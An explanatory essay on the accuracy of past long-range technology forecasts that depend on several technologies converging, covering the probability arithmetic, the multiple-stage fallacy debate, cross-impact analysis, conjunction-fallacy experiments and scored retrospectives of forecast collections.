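# How well past long-range forecasts handled the convergence of several technologies

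## Forecasts that need several technologies, and the arithmetic behind them

A long-range technology forecast states, years or decades ahead, what machines will be able to do and by when. Some forecasts extend a single line of improvement, such as engines wasting less fuel or chips holding more parts. Others describe a product or ability that cannot exist until several separate inventions have arrived and someone has made them work together. Forecasts of the second kind seem likely to turn out worse, because more can go wrong. We have to check the historical record to see whether they did, but we can estimate how large an effect to expect mostly by arithmetic.

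Computing in the 1960s supplies an example of each. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a forecast about one number. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that Moore had drawn a line through five points showing the number of components on the most economical chip between 1959 and 1964. The number doubled every 12 months, and Moore extended the line for a decade. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, he wrote that one piece of silicon might hold as many as 65,000 components by 1975. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in those ten years where Moore had projected ten, so his forecast was off by a factor of two over a period in which the number grew about five-hundredfold.

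Five years before Moore's forecast, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider predicted in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that people and computers would think through problems together in real time, each doing what they did best. The computers of the day could not support this, and Licklider listed what was missing: time sharing (one machine dividing its attention among many users), better memory components, better ways of organising memory, programming languages closer to human speech, and input and output equipment more flexible than an electric typewriter. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Working back from that date, Licklider allowed roughly five years to build the partnership and 15 to use it.

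The items on the list developed at very different speeds. Engineers were already building time-sharing systems when the paper came out. For speech input, Licklider reported that several organisations would happily commit to building a recogniser for 2,000 clearly spoken words within five years. Looking back 64 years later in *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called that estimate significantly over-optimistic.

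### Terms

A *convergence forecast* comes true only if several technical advances arrive and work together. Examples include Licklider's forecast and forecasts of thinking machines, pocket computers, and Eric Drexler's molecular assembler, a proposed machine that would build products by placing reactive molecules with atomic precision. A *single-technology forecast*, like Moore's, concerns one technology or one measurable trend. The *horizon* of a forecast is the number of years from when it is made to the date it names.

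A *required advance* is something that must be achieved for the forecast to come true and that nobody has achieved when the forecaster writes. Parts that already exist do not count. Moore wrote in his article that the electronic wristwatch "needs only a display to be feasible today", and a forecast of such a product is close to a single-technology forecast, however many parts the product has. But getting the parts to work together can also be a required advance, and it is easy to leave off the list.

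*Alternative routes* are different ways of reaching the same result, any one of which is enough. A *common driver* is a single cause, such as cheaper computing, that speeds up several required advances at once.

The two kinds of forecast are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. Doubling the components on a chip every year takes many improvements, and Moore cited advances in photolithography (printing circuit patterns with light) among them when he looked back in 1975. But he had forecast only the total, so if one improvement stalled, another could make up the difference. Licklider's list allowed less substitution, because faster memory does not compensate for the lack of a usable language.

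Convergence forecasts could be "worse" in the sense that they come true less often than other forecasts, or in the sense that they come true less often than their forecasters expected. Only the second is a mistake. A forecaster who gives each five-part invention a 33% chance, and sees a third of them arrive, has judged the odds correctly.

### Multiplying the chances

If a forecast requires five independent advances, each with an 80% chance of arriving by the stated date, the chance that all five arrive is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A forecaster who considers each advance separately will find it likely, even though the forecast as a whole will probably fail. If integrating the five is a sixth requirement, also with an 80% chance, the figure drops to 26%.

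For a five-part forecast to have an 80% chance of coming true, each part must have about a 96% chance. Few people would claim that much certainty about an invention nobody has made. With ten parts, each must have roughly a 98% chance.

These figures assume that the advances are independent, in which case five advances at 80% each have a 33% chance of all succeeding. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It would be 80% if the advances always succeeded or failed together, and zero if at least one always failed, as might happen if they competed for the same money and engineers. The dispute over convergence forecasts is largely about where real technologies fall in that range.

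### Waiting for the slowest part

Many inventions that missed their forecast dates arrived later, so treating each advance as something that either happens or does not is crude. It is often more realistic to assume that every advance will come eventually and to ask how long the last one will take.

A standard simple model gives each advance an exponentially distributed waiting time, so the chance of a breakthrough in the next month is the same however long people have been trying. If the average wait is 10 years, the chance that an advance has arrived by year *t* is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is 63% at year 10. This is more than half because a few very long waits pull the average up. For four independent advances, all pursued from the start, the chance that all four have arrived by year 10 is 0.63 to the fourth power, or 16%.

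The expected wait for all four advances is the sum of the average waits between successes. With four searches running at once, the first success comes after an average of 10/4 = 2.5 years. The second takes another 10/3 = 3.3 years, the third another 5, and the last another 10. The total is 20.8 years, about double the wait for one advance.

All this assumes that work on the four advances can go on at the same time. Licklider gave a reason why it may not. He thought hardly anyone was developing languages for real-time cooperation with a computer because such a language would be of little value until machines could respond to it. If each advance must wait for the one before, all four will take 40 years on average, and the chance of having them all by year 10 is about 2%.

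| Horizon | One advance | Four, side by side | Four, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 39% | 2% | under 1% |
| 10 years | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 20 years | 86% | 56% | 14% |
| 30 years | 95% | 82% | 35% |
| Average wait | 10 years | 21 years | 40 years |

In the side-by-side column, needing all four advances lowers the odds much more at short horizons than at long ones: at 5 years a single advance is about sixteen times as likely to be ready as the full set, while at 30 years the figures are 95% and 82%. A convergence forecast may therefore look hopeless on its due date and fairly good a decade or two later, so its grade depends heavily on how strictly the marker treats the date. The delay also grows slowly as the list lengthens. Going from four advances to eight raises the average wait from 21 years to 27, because most of the extra advances are finished before the slowest one.

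The exponential model probably exaggerates the delay, because its waiting times vary widely and the delay comes entirely from that variation. If each of the four technologies took exactly ten years, all would be ready in year 10, and needing all four would add no delay. Routine engineering with a known method may be closer to that case, while inventions that still need a new idea are presumably closer to the exponential model.

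### Several ways to the same result

Alternative routes to the same result raise the chance of success. The five-part invention has a 33% chance of working. If there are two other ways of getting the same result, each also with a 33% chance, and all three are independent, the probability that all of them fail is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or 30%. That leaves a 70% chance that at least one succeeds.

Licklider's paper contains a small example of this. It proposed that people communicate with computers through speech, a desk surface on which both could write and draw, and a large wall display. The other two did not have to wait when the speech recogniser forecast within five years failed to arrive. Which advances a forecast requires therefore depends partly on its wording. A forecast that computers will take dictation requires speech recognition, but a forecast that people will work with computers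 in real time does not.

Routes are seldom independent, though. Suppose each of the three routes needs five advances, each with an 80% chance of arriving, but all three share the first four. The chance that all four shared advances arrive is 41%. The chance that at least one of the three last steps succeeds is 99%, so the overall chance is still about 41%. That compares with 33% for a single route and 70% for three independent ones.

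*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post by the Effective Altruism Forum user TFD, points out that someone who lists many ways for a thing to happen, and slightly overestimates each, will end up with a large total. Ten mutually exclusive routes with a true chance of 2% each add up to 20%. If each is put at 5%, which feels hardly less cautious, the total is 50%. TFD adds that people rarely write out the sum, and instead call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that it has many routes, which leaves the overestimate implicit.

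### Common drivers

Most technologies do not advance independently of one another. Cheaper computing, for example, helps chemists, aircraft designers and builders of speech recognisers at the same time, and all of them are held back when it fails to arrive.

Suppose, for example, that computing has an 80% chance of becoming much cheaper over the forecast's horizon. Each of five required advances has a 97% chance of arriving if it does and a 12% chance if it does not. Each advance still has an 80% chance overall (0.8 × 0.97 plus 0.2 × 0.12), as before. But the chance of getting all five is now 0.8 × 0.97⁵, or 69%, compared with 33% if the advances were independent. Their common dependence on computing removes about three quarters of the gap between the chance of getting one advance and the chance of getting all five.

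A forecast that depends on a common driver is mostly a forecast about that driver, and it is more likely to fail completely. The chance that none of the five advances arrives is about 3 in 10,000 if they are independent, but 11% if they share the driver. Convergence forecasts that depend on the same driver should therefore tend to succeed or fail together, so a dozen failures that share a stalled driver are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

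Licklider reasoned this way explicitly. Two or three years earlier, he wrote, automatic recognition of sizeable vocabularies had seemed ten or fifteen years off, because it depended on gradually building up knowledge of acoustics and language. Computers could now process speech signals and speed up that work, and many researchers also hoped that clever programs might manage without much of the knowledge. Together these brought the estimate down to "perhaps five years". Computers, the common driver, did keep getting cheaper and faster for decades, but speech recognition advanced much more slowly than expected. Naming a common driver does not establish how strongly it affects each part, and the result of the model above depends entirely on the 97%.

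### The multiple-stage fallacy

Many people judge convergence forecasts by listing the stages, giving each a probability and multiplying the probabilities. People have argued since 2016 about whether forecasts should be judged this way.

The argument started from politics in August 2015, when the American statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes Silver's explanation that this figure follows from a 50% chance of surviving each of the contest's six stages. 0.5 to the sixth power is about 1.6%.

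By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures gave him a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages, or 25% overall, while prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put his chance at 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of AI, then published a short essay that called Silver's way of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. He traced its usual failure to three errors.

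Most importantly, the probability given to each later stage has to assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded, and a world where they have may be quite unlike the present one. A candidate who has won four stages against expectation, for example, is evidently stronger than observers had supposed. In the common-driver model, each of the five advances has an 80% chance when taken alone. Once the first has arrived, computing has very probably become cheap, so the second has a 94% chance and the remaining three have about 97% each. Multiplying the 80% for the first advance by these figures gives the correct answer of 69%, while using 80% for all five gives the wrong one. Yudkowsky doubted that knowing this rule is enough to prevent the mistake, because people revise their views less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see it happen.

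Another error is leaving out alternative routes, so that the forecaster treats a stage as necessary when there is a way round it. Yudkowsky did not think this had played much part in Silver's case. The last error is a habit of choosing middling probabilities. The market price implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and then an 80% chance that he would win the convention, and figures that high sound rash to anyone who has read about overconfidence. But a forecaster who cautiously never goes above 80% for any stage can drive the probability of anything towards zero by adding stages. Ten stages at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%, but if the right figure for each was 98%, the result should have been 82%.

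Trump's nomination cannot settle the merits of the method, because a single event with a 2% chance does sometimes happen. Silver did concede an error. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him in May 2016 as saying "We made a big mistake", which was that the early forecasts had no statistical model behind them. His criticism concerns where the 50% figures came from and leaves open whether multiplying better figures would have been sound.

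Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him. Kaufman answered the criticisms in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He said his probabilities were conditional, as he had noted in a footnote. For instance, his chance that his cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had set the risk that simulating a revived mind would be too expensive fairly low, because a world able to do it would very likely have cheap and powerful computers. He could find only one route to success that was at all likely. He accepted that middling probabilities had been a problem in his first version, where vague "other" categories added up to a 75% chance of failure, but he had corrected this in a later one. He also agreed that it is really hard to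 imagine a world where the early stages have all succeeded, and he considered this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Yudkowsky's essay showed how hard it is to adjust the probabilities of later stages for the success of earlier ones. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that everything up to and including long-term storage would go well. If it did, there must be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become large and successful. In that case far more money and talent would probably be going into revival too, and most of the later risks would shrink. With some thirty stages, nobody can search for all such explanations and adjust every number to fit.

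Kaufman still thought the method was good in general. Thinking through the steps counters the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go more smoothly than they do. He noted that businesses routinely estimate how many people will buy something by multiplying the proportions who pass each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. The comparison is imperfect, because a business can watch thousands of customers pass each step and a forecaster of the first molecular assembler has no such data. Another commenter passed on an anecdote that is more relevant, if accurate. Someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there, who had measured track records, used the technique all the time.

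The name "multiple-stage fallacy" has probably done some harm. Several commenters complained that it blurs the claim that breaking a forecast into stages is a mistake with the claim that people who do so often make particular mistakes. Only the second claim follows from Yudkowsky's three points. Dividing a chain more finely is harmless when done correctly. If an 80% stage is split into two equally likely halves, each has a conditional probability of about 89%, and the product is still 80%. Some chains are also long for good reason. If a forecast requires ten advances, with no way around any of them, and each has a true conditional probability of 90%, the chance that all ten arrive is about 35%, and calling this a fallacy doesn't change it. To object properly to a low product, a critic has to show which stage is avoidable, or which probability should rise once the earlier stages have succeeded,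 and by how much.

### Cross-impact analysis

Professional forecasters had run into the problem of interacting events fifty years earlier and built a method for it. According to *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994), it began in 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked whether one could forecast from people's ideas about how future events might affect each other. Their first version was a card game called Future, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away for its hundredth anniversary. Each card gave a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, the back of the card listed the effects on other events: event 12 becomes 10 percent more likely, event 53 becomes 15 percent less likely. Players could also invest in an event to raise its chances. The best investment was sometimes an event two or three steps before the one they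 wanted, much as a research agency might do better to fund a common driver than the finished machine.

In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program at the University of California, Los Angeles, and published the method. In the version Gordon later described, experts first list the events, usually between 10 and 40, and estimate the probability that each will happen by some date. Then, for every pair, they estimate what the probability of one event would become if the other happened. These estimates fill a table called the cross-impact matrix.

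Gordon's two-event example shows how the answers constrain one another. Let event *n* have a 50% chance and event *m* a 60% chance, and picture 100 possible futures. Event *n* happens in 50 of them and *m* in 60, so the two must coincide in at least 10 futures, and cannot coincide in more than 50. Of the 60 futures that contain *m*, then, between 10 and 50 also contain *n*. The probability of *n* given *m* has to lie between 17% and 83%. In general, the limits are

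(P(n) + P(m) − 1) / P(m) ≤ P(n given m) ≤ P(n) / P(m),

with zero as the lower limit if the left-hand side is negative, and 100% as the upper limit if the right-hand side exceeds it. An expert who says that *m* would make *n* certain, or impossible, has contradicted one of the earlier estimates and must decide which answer to change. Gordon thought that what participants learn in sorting out such contradictions was among the main benefits of the exercise.

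Suppose a convergence forecast requires two advances, *m* with a probability of 60% and *n* with a probability of 50%, and the experts put *n* at 75% if *m* happens. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, against 30% if they were independent. For *n* to keep its overall probability of 50%, its chance without *m* must be 12.5%. The computer works with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Event *n* starts with odds of 1, and *m* raises them to 3, so the program stores a multiplier of 3 for *n* if *m* happens and one seventh if it doesn't. In each run, the program picks an event at random, draws a random number to decide whether it happens, multiplies the odds of the other events accordingly, and repeats this until every event is decided. After many runs, it counts how often each event occurred.

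Calculations for two events can be done just as well by hand. The program is useful when there are dozens of events, or when the user wants to see how fixing the outcome of one changes the probabilities of the others. In an illustration about the chemical industry, Gordon assumed it was certain that computers would take over much of chemical research from laboratory experiments. The probability of declining returns on conventional research then fell from 20% to 13%, and the probability that the industry would expand into textiles rose from 10% to 12%.

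The method has a serious gap for convergence forecasts because it considers events only in pairs. Suppose three advances each have a 50% chance, and knowing whether any one happens reveals nothing about either of the others. The chance of getting all three can still be anywhere from zero to 25%, and judgments about pairs cannot narrow that range. Gordon acknowledged that the important interactions may involve three or more events, and that asking experts about those would enormously increase the work. Pairs alone already require 90 conditional judgments for ten events and 1,560 for forty, and Gordon rated the chance of falling asleep before the end as high. The method also cannot account for events that nobody thought to list.

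Forecasters have kept using cross-impact analysis. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review for firms trying to build artificial general intelligence, suggests it for their most important decisions but warns that it is very complex. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses simulated experts to apply a later variant to the years from 2025 to 2050. Simulated experts do not tire, but using them does not resolve a doubt that Gordon himself raised in 1994. He wrote that the method assumes, at least in some applications, that people estimate conditional probabilities more accurately than unconditional ones, and he described this assumption as unproved. If experts misjudge how two events affect each other, the program will repeat the error in every run.

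## Experiments on how people judge combined events

Forecasters rarely multiply the chances of every advance they are counting on. More often they picture the finished machine and judge how likely it seems. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1950s, mostly with marbles, dice and short written stories. They have usually found that people overestimate how likely an event is when it needs several things to happen. People can do the same for an outcome that could come about in several ways, if someone lists the ways for them.

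### Bets on marbles

In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between pairs of gambles. In the simple gamble, the player drew one marble from a bag that was half red and half white, and won if it was red. In another, the player drew seven times from a bag with 90% red marbles, putting the marble back each time, and won only if all seven were red. In a third, the player won if at least one of seven draws from a bag with 10% red marbles was red.

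The chance of winning is 50% for the simple bet, 48% for seven reds in a row when each draw has a 90% chance of red, and 52% for at least one red in seven draws when each has a 10% chance. Most people preferred seven in a row to the simple bet, and the simple bet to at least one red, so they chose the worse gamble both times. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates for a combined event stay too close to the probability of its parts, seemingly because they start from 90% or 10% and adjust too little. If technology forecasters do the same, they will be too hopeful about an invention that requires many advances and too doubtful about a result that can be reached in many ways.

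These choices show the direction of the error but very little about its size. A person would have chosen the seven-draw bet whether they put the chance of winning it at 51% or 85%.

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured how much people overestimate the chance of two events both happening. Their 29 students at the University of Basel watched a computer draw marbles from five coloured boxes, each with a different mix of solid and striped marbles. After 40 draws from every box, the students estimated the chance of a given result from one box and of a given pair of results from two boxes. Accurate answers improved their odds of a bonus. On average, their estimates were 3 percentage points too high for single draws and 18 points too high for pairs. After another 40 draws per box, they were better at ranking the pairs by likelihood,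 but their estimates for pairs were still 17 points too high on average. In a further experiment, reminding participants of the single-draw chances reduced the overestimate.

Most of the students' answers fitted an average better than a product. In the model that Nilsson and colleagues tested, a person's estimate for two events is

β × (the lower probability) + (1 − β) × (the higher probability),

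where β lies between 0.5 and 1, and they set it to 0.8. For events with chances of 50% and 80%, the model gives 56%. The right answer for independent events is 40%.

The average of several probabilities is never lower than the smallest of them, however many there are. The experiment covered only pairs, but if people also average the probabilities in longer lists, they will judge five advances with an 80% chance each to be about 80% likely to arrive together, and they will judge ten such advances to be just as likely. Multiplying the probabilities gives 33% for five and 11% for ten, so the error would grow with each advance added to the list.

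### Stories that seem likelier with more in them

People sometimes judge a combined event to be more likely than one of its parts. This cannot be right, because every future that contains both A and B also contains B. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate of 31 who was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist, so adding that detail makes the description fit her better, even though it cannot raise the probability.

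Expert knowledge did not help much. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors short case histories, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average across the five cases, 91% of the doctors ranked an atypical symptom as less probable than the same symptom combined with a typical one.

The test closest to technology forecasting was run at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean, an average that suits very small probabilities,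 was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. For a question about oil, the figures were 0.22% for a 30% fall in American consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The comparison also doesn't show which estimate was wrong. Mentioning the invasion may have made a diplomatic break too easy to picture. Alternatively, the people who read only about the break may not have thought of its most likely cause, in which case 0.14% was too low and the longer description partly corrected the oversight. Both explanations are consistent with Tversky and Kahneman's general account, in which people overestimate outcomes that fit a familiar picture and underestimate those that don't. They also warned that they had designed their problems to bring out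 errors, so the percentages don't show how common such errors are in ordinary judgment.

A causal link between two events seems to make people more likely to judge the pair more probable than one of the events alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, the figure dropped to 29%. Convergence forecasts contain many causal links, like the one Licklider drew from better computers to speech recognition, and each step makes the next seem natural.

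### How much depends on the wording

One objection to the Linda problem is that people may take "bank teller", when it stands next to "feminist bank teller", to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Their answer would then be sensible. Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions of the problem that discouraged this reading. They did the same with a question about what share of men in the health survey had had a heart attack and what share both had had one and were over 55.

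| Version of the question | People | Share rating the combination higher |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: which is more probable? | 142 | 85% |
| Linda: rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Linda: "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Linda: which would you bet $10 on? | 60 | 56% |
| Linda: rate each statement, graduate students trained in statistics | 64 | 36% |
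| Heart attacks: give percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Heart attacks: percentages, after estimating the share over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Heart attacks: how many men out of 100? | 117 | 25% |
| Heart attacks: how many out of 100, after estimating the number over 55 | 360 | 11% |

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer drew a broader conclusion from results like those in the last rows. As Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, he argued that many supposed biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. The heart-attack figures give this argument a good deal of support. Asking about frequencies is harder for a single future invention, such as a molecular assembler, because there is no group of 100 cases in which to count how many arrived on time. A forecaster can imagine 100 possible futures, as Gordon did to explain cross-impact analysis, but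 imagined futures are harder to count than men in a survey.

The objection that people read "a diplomatic break" as "a break without an invasion" also fails for the Istanbul forecasters. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the rationality forum LessWrong, points out that people who saw only the diplomatic break had no second statement to contrast it with, so they had no reason to read it that way. The essay then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

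In *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) raise a broader doubt about how far such findings depend on the design of the experiments. In the experiments of the 1950s and 1960s, people often handled real dice or chips and learned from feedback, and a 1967 review found them to be fairly good intuitive statisticians. Lejarraga and Hertwig examined 43 experiments on the conjunction fallacy published after Tversky and Kahneman's paper. Most used written descriptions of people and offered no practice or feedback. The median experiment collected 16 answers from each person, compared with about 78 in the older work. In one comparison they cite, people who read a description solved 18% of problems about updating a probability, while people who learned the same facts from a series of cases solved 79%. Conjunction problems showed a similar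 pattern.

Practice can help, but 80 draws from every box barely reduced the Basel students' overestimates, probably because the students watched single boxes and never saw how often a given pair came up. Technology forecasters are in a similar position. An engineer may have followed memory chips for twenty years without ever seeing memory, speech recognition and a new programming language arrive together.

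Whatever its cause, the effect is easy to reproduce. Nilsson and colleagues count hundreds of studies in which people overestimated the probability of combined events, at least relative to their own estimates for the parts. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another. People appeared to use different strategies across situations, but all of them produced overestimates.

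### Splitting an outcome into parts

The experiments so far suggest that people overestimate the probability of events with many requirements because they fail to discount for them. Other experiments show that a list can also inflate people's estimates by reminding them of more ways for something to happen.

Engineers use a fault tree, a branching diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system, to judge how likely it is to fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people different versions of such diagrams. People were quite insensitive to what the researchers had left out. They gave a cause of failure more weight when it appeared as two branches instead of one, but just adding detail had small effects.

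If a convergence forecast lists the required advances but leaves out integration, readers will probably not notice the gap, and will find the forecast more plausible than it is. Splitting can raise or lower the estimated chance of convergence, depending on whether the forecaster divides up the routes to success or the reasons for failure.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a general account of this. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

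support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

Unpacking a description into named parts tends to raise its support. Suppose that "someone builds a molecular assembler by 2050" has a support of 2 in a reader's mind and "nobody does" has 8. The reader will put the chance at 20%. A forecaster can change that figure without telling the reader anything new about chemistry. If the forecaster names three routes to an assembler, each with a support of 1.5, the total for success becomes 4.5 and the judged chance rises to 36%. If the forecaster instead spells out the obstacles until the support for failure doubles to 16, the chance falls to 11%.

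The theory implies that judgments of two opposite outcomes will add up to 100%, while separate judgments of three or more competing outcomes will usually add up to more. Karmarkar (2022) cites medical examples consistent with this, in which listing the ways a patient might survive raised people's estimates of survival. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) describes how a person judging one option lumps all its rivals into a remainder, which makes them seem weaker than they would one by one. An inventor comparing a favourite design with "some other approach" could easily underestimate the alternatives in this way.

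Unpacking an event into parts does not always raise people's estimates of how likely it is. Wisniewski and colleagues found that it lowered estimates when the parts named were atypical. A list that opens with far-fetched routes to an outcome may therefore make it seem less likely than no list would.

*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) provides good evidence that knowledge does not remove the unpacking effect. It studied how professional observers of world politics think about the past. Those with strong theories and a preference for tidy explanations tended to deny that history could easily have gone another way. Encouraging experts to work through particular what-if scenarios made many of them more open to other outcomes, but the more effort they put in, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many scenarios. Nobody can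 rerun history to find out how likely the alternatives were, so the clearest sign of error is that the probabilities add up to too much.

### Forecasts thirty years ahead

Most of this research tests whether a person's probabilities are consistent with one another, and the marble experiments compare them with odds the researchers set. None of it follows forecasts for decades to see how many came true. A forecaster could obey every rule of probability and still be badly wrong about each advance. Over thirty years, those errors may well be larger than any error in combining the probabilities.

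The marbles in one box also had no influence on the marbles in another. A person who averages the probabilities of five independent advances, each 80% likely, will put the chance of all five at 80%, which is 47 points too high. In the earlier example, where all five depended on cheaper computing, the same answer would be only 11 points too high. Averaging is tolerable when inventions share a strong common driver, so the laboratory results probably exaggerate the mistake for technologies that depend heavily on computing.

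Asking people to estimate the share of men over 55 before they judged the combination cut the error rate in the heart-attack question from 65% to 31%. Writing down the parts therefore helps, though it also exposes the forecaster to the multiple-stage fallacy. The overconfidence in these experiments is thus most likely to affect people who describe one detailed future and judge it as a whole. Many popular predictions about technology are written this way. Someone who extends a trend line, as Moore did, has fewer details to mislead them.

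## Statistical reviews of large collections of forecasts

Several researchers have checked individual predictions in books and reports from the 1960s to the 1990s to find out how many inventions arrived when forecasters said they would. A study that scores each old forecast by a stated rule is a *scored retrospective*. None of the main ones compares convergence forecasts with single-technology forecasts, so their evidence on convergence is indirect, and it depends a good deal on how the forecasts were scored.

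### Rules for marking

The most famous collection is from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel review the list after the century ended. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds independently marked each forecast from 1 to 5. They gave a 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 for a good one that had come true, a 3 for something that might still happen, a 4 for a plain mistake and a 5 for "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower.

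This threshold is stricter than it looks. If seven judges give a 2 and one gives a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. It would pass only if one of the seven had given a 1 instead. Vague forecasts will therefore tend to do badly, since judges are likely to disagree about them.

The American consultancy Tauri Group, later renamed Bryce Space and Technology, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event had to happen within that range.

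Under the 30% rule, a prediction fails if the event comes too early. For a prediction made in 1967 about 2000, the window runs from about 1990 to 2010. If the predicted machine appeared in 1980, the prediction would have satisfied Albright's judges but would fail the 30% rule. If it appeared in 2008, the prediction would pass the 30% rule, but Albright's judges would have rejected it.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, instead assessed how mature the technology was, using the US Department of Defense's nine-step scale of technology readiness levels. They rated a forecast entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any country had built the system and qualified it through tests and demonstrations, which is level 8. A system on sale or in experimental use also counted. They did not require level 9, success in real missions, because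 that depends on whether there is a war. Assessors could also give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a half-true forecast.

Commercial success is a still more demanding test than readiness. In a 2017 review, Jeffrey Funk found that few of the "breakthrough technologies" picked by the magazine MIT Technology Review had gone on to have large markets. A product can be ready and still fail commercially, because it also needs a price people will pay and any other products it depends on.

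Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of this kind and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is hard to learn much from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to mark. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess program would qualify. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two available sources counted people from 15. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and there were usually no rival forecasts of the same events to show how hard those events were to predict. Forecasters also had little incentive to be right, since nobody planned to check. Because no one assigned forecasting methods at random, a method may look good only because people used it on easy questions. Muehlhauser, who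 worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also doubted that the old exercises resembled the organisation's own forecasts.

Vagueness is probably a bigger problem for convergence forecasts than for trend extrapolations, which have to name a quantity and a date. A description of a future machine can leave open how well the machine works, how many people have one and what it costs. If reviewers exclude the vaguest forecasts before scoring, convergence forecasts will make up a smaller share of the sample, and those that remain will be unusually clear.

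### Results

Albright's panel judged that fewer than half of the 100 innovations had arrived in time. Muehlhauser puts the share at about 45%. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in each of the other fields. Bell Labs' summary of the study, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), lists the other eight as infrastructure and transportation, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle.

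The Tauri Group's work began with a study of about 300 technology forecasts for the Pentagon, which Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) published as *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, but that events predicted by experts were the most likely to have happened at all. They concluded that expert judgment is best for predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic machines did better than the rest, but the researchers could not explain why from their data.

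Open Philanthropy then funded a follow-up study. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) collected 761 usable forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents. Mullins could check only 435 of them, of which about 35% succeeded. The success rate was 37% for technology (47 of 128), compared with 41% for demographics and 18% for the economy.

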